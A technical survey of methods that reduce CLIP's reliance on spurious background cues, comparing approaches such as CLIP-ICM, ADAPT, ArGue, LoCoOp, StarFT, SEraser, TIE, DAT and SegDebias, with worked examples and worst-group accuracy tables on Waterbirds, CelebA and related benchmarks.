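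One set of prompts in the image encoder then learns the class, and another learns the guessed label. A projection removes from each set's features the directions the other set uses, and the final training uses GroupDRO with the guessed groups. Zhao and colleagues report the best worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks among methods without group labels.

The procedure finds the cue the classifier relies on most, which is the background only if the background is the stronger cue. In the two-cue example, it would correctly choose the background, which has a weight of 2.94, compared with 2.20 for the bird. If the bird cue predicted the label correctly 97% of the time, its weight would be 3.48. The procedure would then flag the bird as spurious, and GroupDRO would balance the training data with respect to the wrong feature.

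*Causal Disentanglement and Cross Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few Shot Learning* (2025) uses independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the embeddings vary independently. This step needs no labels, so fewer parameters have to be fitted from the small labelled sample. But ICA works best when the features are independent, and plumage and water are correlated in a training set where 95% of waterbirds appear on water. ICA also doesn't identify which components are spurious, so a classifier trained on them could still put most of its weight on water.

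### Changing the background on purpose

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, use interventional data to separate stable from spurious features. In their model, hidden factors produce each image. Invariant factors stay the same in every environment, and variant factors change with the environment. The paper argues that a CLIP embedding is a linear mixture of the two. Ordinary images can't be used to identify which directions of the embedding belong to which kind of factor, but interventional data can, because someone has deliberately changed some of the factors and left the rest alone.

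For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and an image of a gull over the sea has the embedding (0.5, 0.7), while the same gull over grass has (0.3, 0.1). Only the background changed, so the difference, (0.2, 0.6), is a background direction. Multiplying the first number by 3 and subtracting the second gives 0.8 for both images, so this combination is unaffected by the change of background. With 512 numbers and many such pairs, the same method gives a matrix that removes every direction in which the pairs differ.

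Their method, CLIP-ICM, collects such data from images or texts, estimates the matrix, and applies it to both image and text embeddings before comparing them. The encoders stay frozen. Song and colleagues report significant gains over CLIP on the ImageNet variants and on DomainBed, a set of tests on unfamiliar image domains.

The features removed depend on how the paired images differ. Pairs that differ in colour would remove colour from the comparison, including plumage colour, while pairs that differ in drawing style would leave the sea background in. By choosing the alteration, the researcher specifies which features to discard, as background labels would, but one alteration can cover a whole dataset.

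To show the need for this, Song and colleagues tested CLIP on Terra Incognita, a set of wild animal photographs from four locations. A linear classifier trained on frozen image embeddings from three locations averaged 60.2% accuracy on the fourth, compared with 83.0% when trained on the test location itself. Fine-tuning the image encoder on base classes raised average accuracy on those classes in a new location from 33.9% to 63.6% but lowered it on unseen classes from 34.5% to 24.6%. Backgrounds probably contribute to these gaps, but lighting, camera angle and the mix of species at each location could also contribute.

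*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* offers some support for the idea that backgrounds occupy their own directions in embedding space. It pastes objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 images, then adds the embedding of each object to the embedding of its background. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the cosine similarity between this sum and the embedding of the combined image averaged 0.82, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet's labels. The score is partly high because CLIP's image embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, so even mismatched pairs would score well above zero. A cosine of 0.82 also corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, so splitting an embedding linearly into object and background can be useful but is unlikely to be exact.

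*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* uses interventions to train the image encoder itself. For each object, it averages CLIP's embeddings over many random backgrounds, which keeps the object and cancels most of what distinguishes one background from another. The encoder then learns to produce that average whatever the background. The paper reports worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds, even when the later training set contained no birds on unusual backgrounds, compared with 51.3% for zero-shot CLIP. No split learned from class labels alone has shown a result this strong, but the pre-training images were also birds pasted onto scenes, much like the Waterbirds test images, and the method changes CLIP's weights.

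### Decoy prompts that absorb shortcuts

*Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents ADAPT, a method that puts shortcuts in a separate prompt and discards that prompt. ADAPT addresses adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes computed to make the classifier fail, rather than changes in background. The shortcuts are patterns in the perturbations of base-class images that help a prompt resist attacks on those classes but do not carry over to new classes.

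A simulation with two features illustrates the idea. One feature represents the real meaning, with class averages at +1.5 and −1.5, and the other is a shortcut, with averages at +3.0 and −3.0. Both have a standard deviation of 0.4, so either one alone separates the training classes almost perfectly. For the new classes, the shortcut changes sign and the real feature stays the same. Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning had 0% robustness on these classes.

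The best linear classifier for the training data weights each feature in proportion to the distance between the class averages, so the shortcut gets twice the weight of the real feature. This makes the classifier fail when the shortcut flips, even without an attack. A typical positive example scores 1.5 + 2 × 3.0 = 7.5 in training and 1.5 − 2 × 3.0 = −4.5 after the flip. The score has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so practically every example is misclassified. In the simulation, a second prompt, the decoy, learns the shortcut direction, and the real prompt must stay at right angles to that direction, so it can use only the real feature.

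In the full method, each training step first computes perturbed images that fool the real prompt and then updates one decoy, picked at random from a small pool. The decoy learns to classify the perturbed images while moving away from the text embeddings of hand-written prompts. The real prompt also learns to classify them, with two extra penalties:

```
L_real  =  cross-entropy  +  β × |t - t_hand|  +  λ × cos²( mean(t), mean(t_decoy) )
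```

Here t is the text embeddings of the real prompt, t_hand is those of the hand-written one, and the means run over all classes. The first penalty keeps the real prompt close to the hand-written one, and the second pushes it toward a right angle with the decoy. The classifier uses only the real prompt at test time.

The second penalty constrains the classifier less than it appears to in the simulation, because it applies only to the average of the class embeddings, and a component that all classes share has almost no effect on the prediction. Suppose the embedding of "waterbird" is a common vector plus a water vector, and that of "landbird" is the same common vector minus the water vector. Their average contains no water component, so it can be orthogonal to a decoy that points toward water. The penalty is then zero even though the classifier relies entirely on water to distinguish the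 classes.

Chen and colleagues prove that predictions on new classes can't change under any shift in the shortcut if

```
γ  >  2 × ε_sem  +  2 × B × ε_U
```

where γ is the margin by which the hand-written prompt classifies the real content correctly, ε_sem is the largest distance any class embedding has moved from its hand-written version, B is the largest size of the shortcut in an image, and ε_U is the largest shortcut component in any class embedding. The condition is very strict for CLIP, whose margins are often a few hundredths. With γ = 0.03, no embedding may move by more than 0.015, which means a cosine of at least 0.9999 with the hand-written version. The proof also assumes that the hand-written embeddings contain no shortcut, which would not hold for one that CLIP had before tuning.

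The experiments cover 11 datasets, split into base and unseen classes, with 16 images per base class. The perturbations change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range.

| Method | Base, clean images | Base, perturbed | Unseen, clean images | Unseen, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, a perturbation-resistant CLIP, no prompt tuning | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| ordinary adversarial prompt tuning | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |
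| ADAPT | 60.04 | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 |
| ADAPT without the right-angle penalty | 60.19 | 27.56 | 37.52 | 13.16 |
| ADAPT without the closeness penalty | 58.34 | 27.37 | 34.14 | 12.54 |

ADAPT recovers most of what ordinary adversarial prompt tuning loses on unseen classes, though it stays slightly below TeCoA there. Removing the closeness penalty lowers accuracy more than removing the right-angle penalty, particularly on clean images, where the drops are 4.8 and 1.5 points. The decoys seem to help against perturbations, since accuracy on perturbed images of unseen classes falls by 2.5 points without the right-angle penalty. Because that penalty acts on the average embedding, the gain may come as much from constraining the prompt in general as from removing a particular shortcut. Repeating the comparison on Waterbirds, with clean images and changing backgrounds, would show whether decoys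 can also absorb a background cue.

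## Teaching the prompt that background descriptions carry no class

A user can also describe a shortcut in words and train the prompt to ignore the description. In *ArGue* (2024), Tian, Zou and colleagues do this with the phrase "the background of a [class]", training the prompt so that texts containing the phrase favour no class. They call this negative prompting. They also have a language model describe what each class looks like, and most of the method's gain comes from these descriptions.

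### Descriptions written without the images

Tian and colleagues ask the language model GPT-3 what each class looks like, giving it a giraffe and a laptop as worked examples. They word the question three ways and collect 15 descriptions, or attributes, per class, such as "has round, yellow eyes" for a tiger cat. GPT-3 isn't given the training images, so it can't pick up coincidental correlations from them.

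The next step sorts the attributes into three clusters with similar CLIP embeddings and keeps the one in each cluster that is closest to the class's images. This removes words such as "sweet", which no photograph shows. For an apple in ImageNet-Sketch, it picks black and white over red. (If the tests on sketches used attributes chosen this way, the classifier had information about the test images that CoOp lacked.)

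Each class then has three prompts, made of four shared context vectors, the class name and one attribute. Their embeddings w_i1 to w_i3 share the class's score:

```
                      sum over a of exp( cos(w_ia, f) / τ )
p(class i | image) = ----------------------------------------
                     sum over j, a of exp( cos(w_ja, f) / τ )
```

Training minimises cross-entropy on these probabilities. An extra loss keeps each learned text close to its hand-written counterpart, "a photo of a [class] [attribute]".

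A language model can still bring in backgrounds, because its description of a class can include where the class is usually found. The supplement to the 2023 preprint of *ArGue* lists 15 attributes for the oxeye daisy, including "grows in abundance in meadows" and "grows in grassland habitats". If the training photographs show daisies in meadows, selecting attributes by their similarity to those photographs favours attributes like these.

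One attribute can also dominate the sum. If a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with the meadow text and 0.27 and 0.25 with the other two, then at τ = 0.01 the meadow text supplies 95% of the class's total. Tian and colleagues want the model to be confident in every attribute of the correct class, but high confidence in one is enough to satisfy the formula.

### The loss and its missing minus sign

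The negative prompt for a class consists of the same context vectors, the words "the background of a" and the class name. For each image, these texts give class probabilities p_neg, which should all equal 1/K for K classes. The loss that achieves this is

```
L_neg  =  - sum over classes i of  ln p_neg(i | image)
```

Both the preprint and the published version omit the minus sign. With two classes, the sum of the logarithms is −1.39 for a 50/50 prediction and −4.62 for a 99/1 prediction. Minimising the sum as printed would therefore favour confident predictions, and the loss would fall without limit as one probability approached zero. With the minus sign, the values are 1.39 and 4.62, so minimising the loss favours the uniform prediction.

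This holds for any number of classes. The logarithm is concave, so the average of K log-probabilities can't exceed the logarithm of their average, ln(1/K), and reaches it only when all the probabilities are equal. Tian and colleagues say they want to maximise entropy, which is also highest for a uniform prediction, so the omission is probably a typing error.

Dividing the corrected loss by K gives ordinary cross-entropy with a target of 1/K for every class. Its gradient with respect to each similarity is (p_i − 1/K)/τ. If "the background of a waterbird" gets 90% and "the background of a landbird" 10%, the gradients at τ = 0.01 are 40 and −40, so training lowers the first similarity and raises the second. DiMPLe applies a penalty with the same goal to the spurious half of its split embeddings.

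This loss can affect the classifier only through the context vectors that the attribute prompts and negative prompts share, because the classifier never uses the negative prompts. A context that worked like "the habitat of a" might make the negative prompts favour a class, and the loss would then discourage it. But the loss would also be at its minimum if every negative prompt had the same embedding, even if the embedding of "waterbird" still pointed toward water.

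The loss is also computed on the whole image, including the bird. To reach a uniform prediction, the negative prompts must ignore the bill and plumage as well as the water. Tian and colleagues suggest a further benefit, that the model relies less on the class name and more on the attributes.

### How much negative prompting adds

Tian and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, starting from the 2022 CoOp scores, and measured average accuracy on the usual 11 datasets.

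| Version | Base classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, 2022 | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| with attributes | 83.51 | 75.50 | 79.30 |
| with the loss toward hand-written texts | 83.54 | 77.57 | 80.44 |
| with selected attributes (ArGue) | 83.69 | 78.07 | 80.78 |
| with negative prompting (ArGue-N) | 83.77 | 78.74 | 81.18 |

Negative prompting accounts for 0.67 of the 15.52 points gained on unseen classes, and the attributes account for 12.28. Part of the 12.28 may come from shorter training, since CoOp reaches 70.03% when tuned for only 10 passes.

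Two thirds of the gain from negative prompting comes from two datasets, Flowers102 (+2.55) and EuroSAT (+2.44). Tian and colleagues attribute the improvement on flowers and pets to background shortcuts, and the lack of improvement on textures to the absence of a background. EuroSAT doesn't fit this explanation, because its satellite images have no separate background either. Its scores are also noisy.

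The results on the altered versions of ImageNet are also hard to reconcile with the claim that negative prompting removes shortcuts.

| Test set | Zero-shot | CoOp | ArGue | ArGue-N | Gain from negative prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.73 | 71.51 | 71.57 | 71.84 | +0.27 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.83 | 64.20 | 64.57 | 65.02 | +0.45 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.15 | 47.99 | 48.92 | 49.25 | +0.33 |
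| ImageNet-A | 47.77 | 49.71 | 50.93 | 51.47 | +0.54 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.96 | 75.21 | 76.56 | 76.96 | +0.40 |

Tian and colleagues argue that these sets break the link between backgrounds and labels, citing the sketches, which have no background. But the gain on sketches is the smallest of the four, and smaller than the gain on ImageNetV2, whose new photographs presumably show objects in much the same places as ImageNet does. The gain on ImageNet-A fits their argument, but it is only 0.27 points larger than the gain on ImageNet itself. They also chose the weight of the negative loss using accuracy on these same five sets, which favours the version that uses it.

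An experiment with coloured digits gives much better evidence. Each handwritten digit had its own background colour in the training images, but the colours were random in the test images. A classifier that used only colour would be right about 10% of the time. CoOp scored 78.32%, so it had learned mostly shape but still relied on colour. Adding the negative prompt "the background of a [digit]" raised accuracy to 86.01%, and naming each colour, as in "the green background of a zero", raised it to 92.19%. These runs used no attributes, so the whole gain comes from the negative prompts.

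### Later scores

Later methods score higher than ArGue-N, though only slightly on unseen classes. *ProCAP* (2026) reports higher base accuracy but lower unseen accuracy. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for other methods, including MMRL, DeAR, and PromptKD combined with ATPrompt, and adds its own run of CoOp on PE-Core, a newer image-text model. All methods above the last row use CLIP's ViT-B/16.

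| Method | Base classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArGue-N | 83.8 | 78.7 | 81.2 |
| MMRL | 85.7 | 77.2 | 81.2 |
| *ProCAP* | 85.4 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| DeAR | 85.9 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| PromptKD with ATPrompt | 87.1 | 81.8 | 84.4 |
| CoOp on PE-Core ViT-B/16 | 89.2 | 81.3 | 85.1 |

PromptKD with ATPrompt uses unlabelled images, text from a language model, or both, while DeAR uses no extra data. The best average Bensaid and colleagues found for a CLIP ViT-B/16 on the four altered versions of ImageNet is 61.6%, compared with 60.7% for ArGue-N.

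Changing the encoder matters more than changing the prompt. Without tuning, PE-Core ViT-B/16 has 85.8% accuracy on the unseen classes, above every row in the table. CoOp lowers this by 4.5 points, close to the 4.2 points by which it lowers CLIP's accuracy in the 2026 rerun, so a stronger encoder doesn't prevent the loss. Prompt tuning methods that stay close to hand-written texts do better, and one of them, KgCoOp, reaches 86.8%.

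### Image patches instead of a phrase

In *LoCoOp*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) also train for uninformative predictions, but on parts of the image. They want to detect images of unknown classes, which a classifier should reject instead of assigning to a known class. They suspected that CoOp pulls the text embeddings toward backgrounds, so that a picture of scenery can be mistaken for a known object.

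CLIP's ViT-B/16 divides an image into 14 × 14 patches, and the model's own projections can turn each patch into a vector comparable with text. LoCoOp ranks the 1,000 ImageNet classes for each patch. If the correct class is not among the top 200, LoCoOp treats the patch as irrelevant to the class. The loss is then

```
L  =  L_CoOp  -  0.25 × (entropy of the class probabilities on irrelevant patches)
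```

Here the loss includes the minus sign, so training raises the entropy. The loss also acts on the text embeddings that the classifier uses. If "waterbird" matches an irrelevant patch of water better than "landbird" does, the loss pulls the two scores together, whereas ArGue's loss changes them only indirectly.

However, LoCoOp can miss background patches that are correlated with the class. If a patch of sea strongly suggests "gull", gull will be among its top 200 classes, so LoCoOp won't flag it. LoCoOp also repeats the selection as the prompt changes, so it can stop flagging a patch once the prompt has learned the shortcut. Waterbirds has two classes, so only the top one could count, and the method would flag water mainly behind landbirds, which are the rare images.

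LoCoOp helps detect unknown classes. With 16 images per class and a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, CoOp wrongly accepts 30.67% of unknown images and LoCoOp 28.66%. The improvement is largest on two collections of scenes, SUN (28.48% to 23.44%) and Places (36.49% to 32.87%), as one would expect if the text embeddings had moved away from scenery. On plants and animals from iNaturalist, LoCoOp is slightly worse than CoOp (16.05% against 14.60%).

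Ordinary ImageNet accuracy falls from 72.1% to 71.7%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that the prompt has lost useful cues, such as the grass behind a dog. With one training image per class, accuracy rises from 66.23% to 66.88%, probably because the patches supply extra training signal when there are few labelled images.

### Descriptions that hold a model in place

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, use descriptions of spurious features while fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights, so their method is not prompt tuning. They ask GPT-3.5 to list likely spurious correlations in image classification, and it names general ones such as background, texture and resolution. Further questions turn these into phrases such as "in the snow" and "on the beach". During fine-tuning on ImageNet, StarFT attaches the background phrases to the class texts and adds a penalty:

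```
L  =  L_match  +  λ × KL( q_zero-shot ‖ q_tuned )
```

L_match is CLIP's own matching loss, and q is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the altered texts of the wrong classes. The weight λ starts at 0.5 and shrinks during training.

StarFT's target is the untuned model's prediction, whereas ArGue and LoCoOp aim for a uniform one. StarFT can therefore discourage shortcuts learned during tuning, but its penalty preserves those already in the untuned model. If untuned CLIP already links snow with huskies more than with other dogs, the penalty is zero when the tuned model does the same.

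Kim and colleagues then tested the models on Waterbirds, without training on it. Worst-group accuracy was 25.9% for the zero-shot model, 21.5% after fine-tuning with the matching loss alone, and 40.2% with StarFT. Average accuracy also rose, from 87.1% before tuning to 90.1% with StarFT. The penalty only holds the model near its starting point, so it can't account for the 14.3-point gain in worst-group accuracy over the zero-shot model. Better recognition of birds, learned from ImageNet, may be part of the reason.

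The content of the descriptions hardly mattered on the altered versions of ImageNet. The matching loss alone averaged 60.6%. Adding the penalty raised this to 63.2% with plain class texts, 63.8% with random words added to those texts, and 64.2% with spurious descriptions added instead. So only 0.4 of the 3.6 points came from naming spurious features, and the rest came from staying close to the original model. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison on Waterbirds, where the descriptions might matter more.

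### One phrase for every shortcut

*ArGue*'s phrase can describe only spurious features in the background. On CelebA, the cue for hair colour is gender, which "the background of a blond person" doesn't mention. *ArGue* acknowledges in its supplement that the shortcuts in textures and satellite images don't come from backgrounds, and suggests writing negative prompts for each dataset. The experiment with coloured digits shows the benefit, but it worked because the researchers had chosen the colours themselves. With real data, someone has to find the shortcut before writing a prompt for it, as in *Debiased Prompt Tuning*.

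A uniform target also treats every background as uninformative, although scenery is often good evidence. There is little sign that ArGue-N stopped using that evidence. When Tian and colleagues applied a prompt learned on ImageNet to the ten other datasets, negative prompting raised average accuracy from 73.2% to 74.2%. The largest gain, 3.2 points, was on SUN397, whose classes are scenes, so a classifier that ignored scenery should have done worse there. The second largest was on textures. Negative prompting therefore probably helps mostly by regularizing the context vectors in general, as other auxiliary losses do.

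## Correcting the prompt at test time, without labelled training images

The methods in the previous sections finish training before deployment. The methods in this section correct the classifier separately for each test image. They don't require a training run on labelled images, but several need other information, such as an object mask or the name of the background.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) began *Spurious Feature Eraser* by observing that CLIP's ViT-B/32 recognised only 42.0% of spiders pictured on a beach. When they removed the background with a segmentation model, accuracy rose to 90.4%. They describe this as a 48% improvement, but it is a rise of 48 percentage points, which more than doubled accuracy.

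The SpiderCrab dataset favours a large effect. Ma and colleagues chose animals that CLIP confuses, swapped their usual habitats, used an image generator to make the pictures and discarded the failed ones. The gain from removing the background was smaller on CamelDeer, a similar set with camels on grass and deer in deserts (66.4% to 87.2%), and smaller still on Waterbirds (40.0% to 51.5%).

The reported averages on SpiderCrab fit two groups of equal size, in which case accuracy on crabs would have risen from 90.0% to 92.4%. The overall gain therefore doesn't come from CLIP answering "spider" more often. CLIP's embedding evidently contained enough information to identify the spider, but the beach outweighed it.

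### Tuning until the background favours no class

Their method, SEraser, keeps the whole image and changes the prompt instead. It takes three steps for each test image:

1. It collects regions or pictures likely to contain spurious features. These can be the background from a segmentation model, the four corner patches of the image, or similar pictures from a dataset that contains none of the classes.
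2. Starting from a hand-written prompt such as "a photo of a", it tunes the context vectors until these pictures favour no class.
3. It classifies the original image with the tuned prompt.

The loss in the second step compares the class probabilities on a collected picture with a uniform prediction over the K classes:

```
L_erase  =  KL( p_region ‖ uniform )  =  ln K  -  entropy( p_region )
```

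Suppose the embedding of a waterbird in a forest is the average of a bird part and a forest part. The bird part's cosine similarity is 0.02 higher with "waterbird" than with "landbird", and the forest part's is 0.03 higher with "landbird". The whole image's similarity is then 0.005 higher with "landbird", which gives that class a probability of 62% at τ = 0.01. If tuning removes the forest part's difference and leaves the bird part's unchanged, the image's similarity is 0.01 higher with "waterbird", which gets a probability of 73%.

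The loss has a small gradient when the shortcut is very strong. With two classes, its gradient with respect to each image-text similarity is about 20 when the background gives one class a probability of 90%, but only about 5 at 99%. ArGue's loss for negative prompts has the same minimum, but its gradients at those probabilities are 40 and 49.

A prompt could also reach zero loss by making all class embeddings identical, which would destroy the classifier. To prevent this in the tests with segmentation masks, Ma and colleagues also rewarded confident predictions on the rest of the image and randomly altered the images. In these tests, the mask therefore also marked which part of the image to rely on, although they present SEraser as needing to know only what to ignore.

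### Confident agreement across crops

Ordinary test-time prompt tuning (TPT), introduced in 2022, moves predictions in the opposite direction. It makes many altered copies of the test image, mostly crops, and computes class probabilities for each. It keeps the copies with the most confident predictions, averages their probabilities, and tunes the prompt to lower the entropy of that average. The idea is that a crop without the object will give an uncertain prediction and be discarded.

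A strong background cue breaks this assumption. Suppose the model gives "landbird" a 95% probability on crops that show mostly forest, and "waterbird" 60% on crops that show mostly the waterbird. The entropies are 0.20 and 0.67, so the filter keeps the forest crops. Tuning then pushes the probability of "landbird" from 95% toward 100%.

The general reason is that entropy measures confidence, not correctness, as Song, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*. They show cases in which TPT became more confident but was wrong. Their method stores features from earlier test images with confident predictions and uses them to correct later predictions. But if backgrounds make wrong predictions confident, the stored features will contain the same shortcut.

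The results from Ma and colleagues are worst-group accuracies in percent for ViT-B/32.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Background removed | TPT | SEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.0 | 51.5 | 34.4 | 65.3 |
| CamelDeer | 66.4 | 87.2 | 55.3 | 91.6 |
| SpiderCrab | 42.0 | 90.4 | 72.5 | 94.7 |

TPT lowers worst-group accuracy on two datasets but raises it by 30 points on SpiderCrab, possibly because the most confident crops there mostly show the animal.

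SEraser beat background removal by 14 points on Waterbirds, and by 18 points with ViT-L/14 (58.9% compared with 40.8%). One possible reason is CLIP's general bias toward "landbird". Making the prompt neutral on the background picture also reduces that bias, whereas removing the background does not. On BLIP-2, another image-text model, SEraser was no better than background removal (34.7% compared with 35.1%), and average accuracy fell by two points.

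SEraser, using corner patches and reference pictures but no masks, raised accuracy from 12.1% to 28.9% on bird species and from 42.1% to 49.7% on ImageNet-A. TPT scored 8.7% and 49.7%. These tests focus on challenging classes, where the starting text embeddings did badly, so they probably favor any method that moves those embeddings. SEraser also helped when the patches came from random places and could include the object, so part of its gain may have little to do with backgrounds.

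### What tuning costs per image

TPT and SEraser, like CoCoOp, have to run the text encoder again for every image. At each tuning step, they run it forward and backward for every class. This takes little compute with two classes, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes mean 1,000 texts per step.

Ma and colleagues don't report a time per image. *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes prompt-based test-time methods as computationally intensive, and gives this as the reason that later methods store image features instead. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a benchmark of test-time adaptation for CLIP-type models, reports that adaptation also reduces trustworthiness.

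### Choosing a template for each image

Several methods avoid this drawback by not tuning at all. SAGE, from Ye and colleagues, starts with 80 hand-written templates. For each image, it computes the gap between the highest and lowest class similarity under each template, then classifies the image with the template that gives the largest gap.

Ye and colleagues argue that a template affected by the background gives the classes similar scores, so a large gap suggests that the template responds to the object. But a strong background cue can also produce a large gap. For an image of a waterbird in a forest, if "landbird" leads by 0.04 under one template because of the forest and "waterbird" leads by 0.01 under another, SAGE picks the first template and misclassifies the image. With two classes, the template with the largest gap also has the lowest entropy, so SAGE favours low-entropy predictions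 as TPT does, but it chooses among 80 fixed prompts.

SAGE improves worst-group accuracy on average. Over five models, mean worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 36.2% with all 80 templates averaged, 40.1% with a random template and 44.9% with SAGE. On CelebA, the figures were 73.2%, 74.9% and 80.6%. For the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, however, SAGE scored 41.3%, compared with 45.8% for a random template and 48.4% for all 80 averaged.

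### Shifting the image embedding

TIE, from Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, changes the image embedding and leaves the prompt alone. A user writes a text for each background, such as "a photo with a water background", and the text encoder turns it into a direction v_a of length 1. TIE then moves every image with background a the same distance in the opposite direction:

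```
f_new  =  f  -  λ_a × v_a ,      λ_a  =  average of (f · v_a) over images with background a
```

The effect on the scores is simple. The lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" changes by

```
- λ_a × (w_waterbird - w_landbird) · v_a
```

which is the same for every image with that background. TIE therefore sets a separate threshold for "waterbird" on each background. For example, if λ_a is 0.25 and the water text has a cosine of 0.80 with "waterbird" and 0.74 with "landbird", the lead of "waterbird" on water drops by 0.015, or 1.5 after division by τ.

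Knowing the background is therefore important. The main version of TIE uses the true background label of each test image, while TIE\* has CLIP guess it. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with true labels and 61.6% with guesses. With the ResNet-50, TIE\* (34.1%) was slightly worse than no correction (35.4%). For ViT-B/32, a small network trained on 1,000 images with labelled backgrounds closed nearly all of the gap between TIE\* and TIE. TIE also needs a collection of images to estimate λ_a, so it can't work from a single test image.

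TIE improved results on skin lesions as well as birds. In a dataset where coloured patches appear beside benign lesions, it raised a biomedical CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 65.9%, or to 61.1% with guessed labels.

### A correction based on labelled neighbours

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAT, a successor to TIE. DAT gathers a reference set of images for each group and measures how far a test image lies from the dense part of each set. This measure, D, is about 1 for a typical member and larger for an outlier. DAT also writes a text for each group, such as a waterbird with a water background, and divides the image's similarity to that text by D to the power λ. It then compares the corrected scores, along with each class's average, and predicts the class with the highest score.

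On Waterbirds λ is 10, which makes the correction very strong. If the similarity is 0.25, raising D from 1.00 to 1.01 lowers the corrected score from 0.25 to 0.226, a drop as large as the gaps that usually decide a CLIP classification. DAT's predictions therefore probably depend mostly on the reference images, much like those of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Those images have class labels. On Waterbirds, DAT uses 56 images per group from the training set, which contains only 56 waterbirds on land. The variant DAT\* predicts the backgrounds but still uses the class labels. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues regard the method as zero-shot because no model weights change, but it depends on labelled images from the task.

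It scores well on Waterbirds, with 83.3% accuracy on the worst group. On a set of chest X-rays, DAT reached 65.2% and TIE 52.2%. These figures match 15 and 12 correct out of 23, so the difference may be three images.

### Repainting the background

*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) also neutralises the background, but by changing its pixels. A detector and a segmentation model outline the bird, or the hair in CelebA. An optimiser then adjusts the remaining pixels until the background image has the same cosine similarity with every class text, to within 0.001. SegDebias pastes the object back and classifies the result with ordinary CLIP.

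Most of the improvement doesn't require the optimisation. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 45.3% with the original images, 56.5% with the bird alone, 64.3% with the bird on random noise and 71.6% with the full method. The gains were smaller for ViT-B/32 (41.5% to 50.2%) and ViT-B/16 (25.8% to 36.4%), and average accuracy fell by 8 and 5 points respectively.

The pixel optimisation takes under 70 milliseconds per image on average on an Nvidia A100, not counting the detector and the segmentation model. Wu and Cai stress that the method needs no knowledge of the spurious feature. Someone must still name the region that matters, which is easy for "bird" and "hair" but harder for a class such as "kitchen".

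### Scores side by side

The table shows worst-group accuracies in percent for ViT-L/14. Each row has its own zero-shot baseline because the papers used different texts.

| Method | Waterbirds, zero-shot | Waterbirds, corrected | CelebA, zero-shot | CelebA, corrected | Extra information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEraser | 32.9 | 58.9 | – | – | object mask for each test image |
| SAGE | 27.6 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 83.9 | none |
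| TIE | 31.9 | 78.8 | 73.4 | 84.6 | true background or gender of each test image |
| TIE\* | 31.9 | 61.6 | 73.4 | 82.0 | names of the spurious features |
| TIE\*, rerun by Ye and colleagues | 27.6 | 39.1 | 74.0 | 83.5 | names of the spurious features |
| SegDebias | 45.3 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 81.6 | name of the object region |
| DAT\* | 31.9 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 84.9 | labelled reference images |
| DAT | 31.9 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 84.9 | labelled reference images with group labels |

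On Waterbirds, the methods that use more information generally score higher. SAGE uses the least and has the lowest score in its developers' tests. The two results for TIE\* differ by 22.5 points, which is more than most methods differ from each other, so a ranking of the middle rows would be unreliable.

The methods differ much less on CelebA, where they all score between 81% and 85%. Untuned CLIP scores about 73% there and probably has little gender shortcut to remove. Debiased Prompt Tuning, which does train on labelled images, reached 86.5% on Waterbirds and 88.4% on CelebA with the same encoder.

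### When masking makes things worse

SEraser and SegDebias both work best when a mask separates the spurious feature from the object. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* tests a low-compute form of masking on eight datasets, using a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. The method sorts each image's patches into three clusters, keeps one as the object, blanks the rest and processes only half of the patches.

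| Dataset | Worst group, whole image | Worst group, masked |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8 | 67.3 |
| UrbanCars | 22.8 | 40.3 |
| CelebA | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| MetaShift | 86.7 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5 | 26.3 |
| OxfordPets | 52.6 | 0.0 |
| Caltech101 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-D | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Masking helps on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the background correlates with the class, but hurts on CelebA, where the gender cue is in the face. Masking causes more of the CelebA loss than dropping half the patches does, since masking alone gives 65.2% and dropping patches alone gives 74.9%. The collapse on pets and everyday objects suggests that the masks are also poor. Keeping one cluster of three can delete much of the animal, so a better segmentation model might reduce the loss.

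The study proposes a way to predict whether masking will help. It recommends masking if the background patches are more similar than the object patches to a text such as "a photo of a bird". This gave the right answer on seven of the eight datasets, counting ImageNet-D, where accuracy was zero with or without masking.

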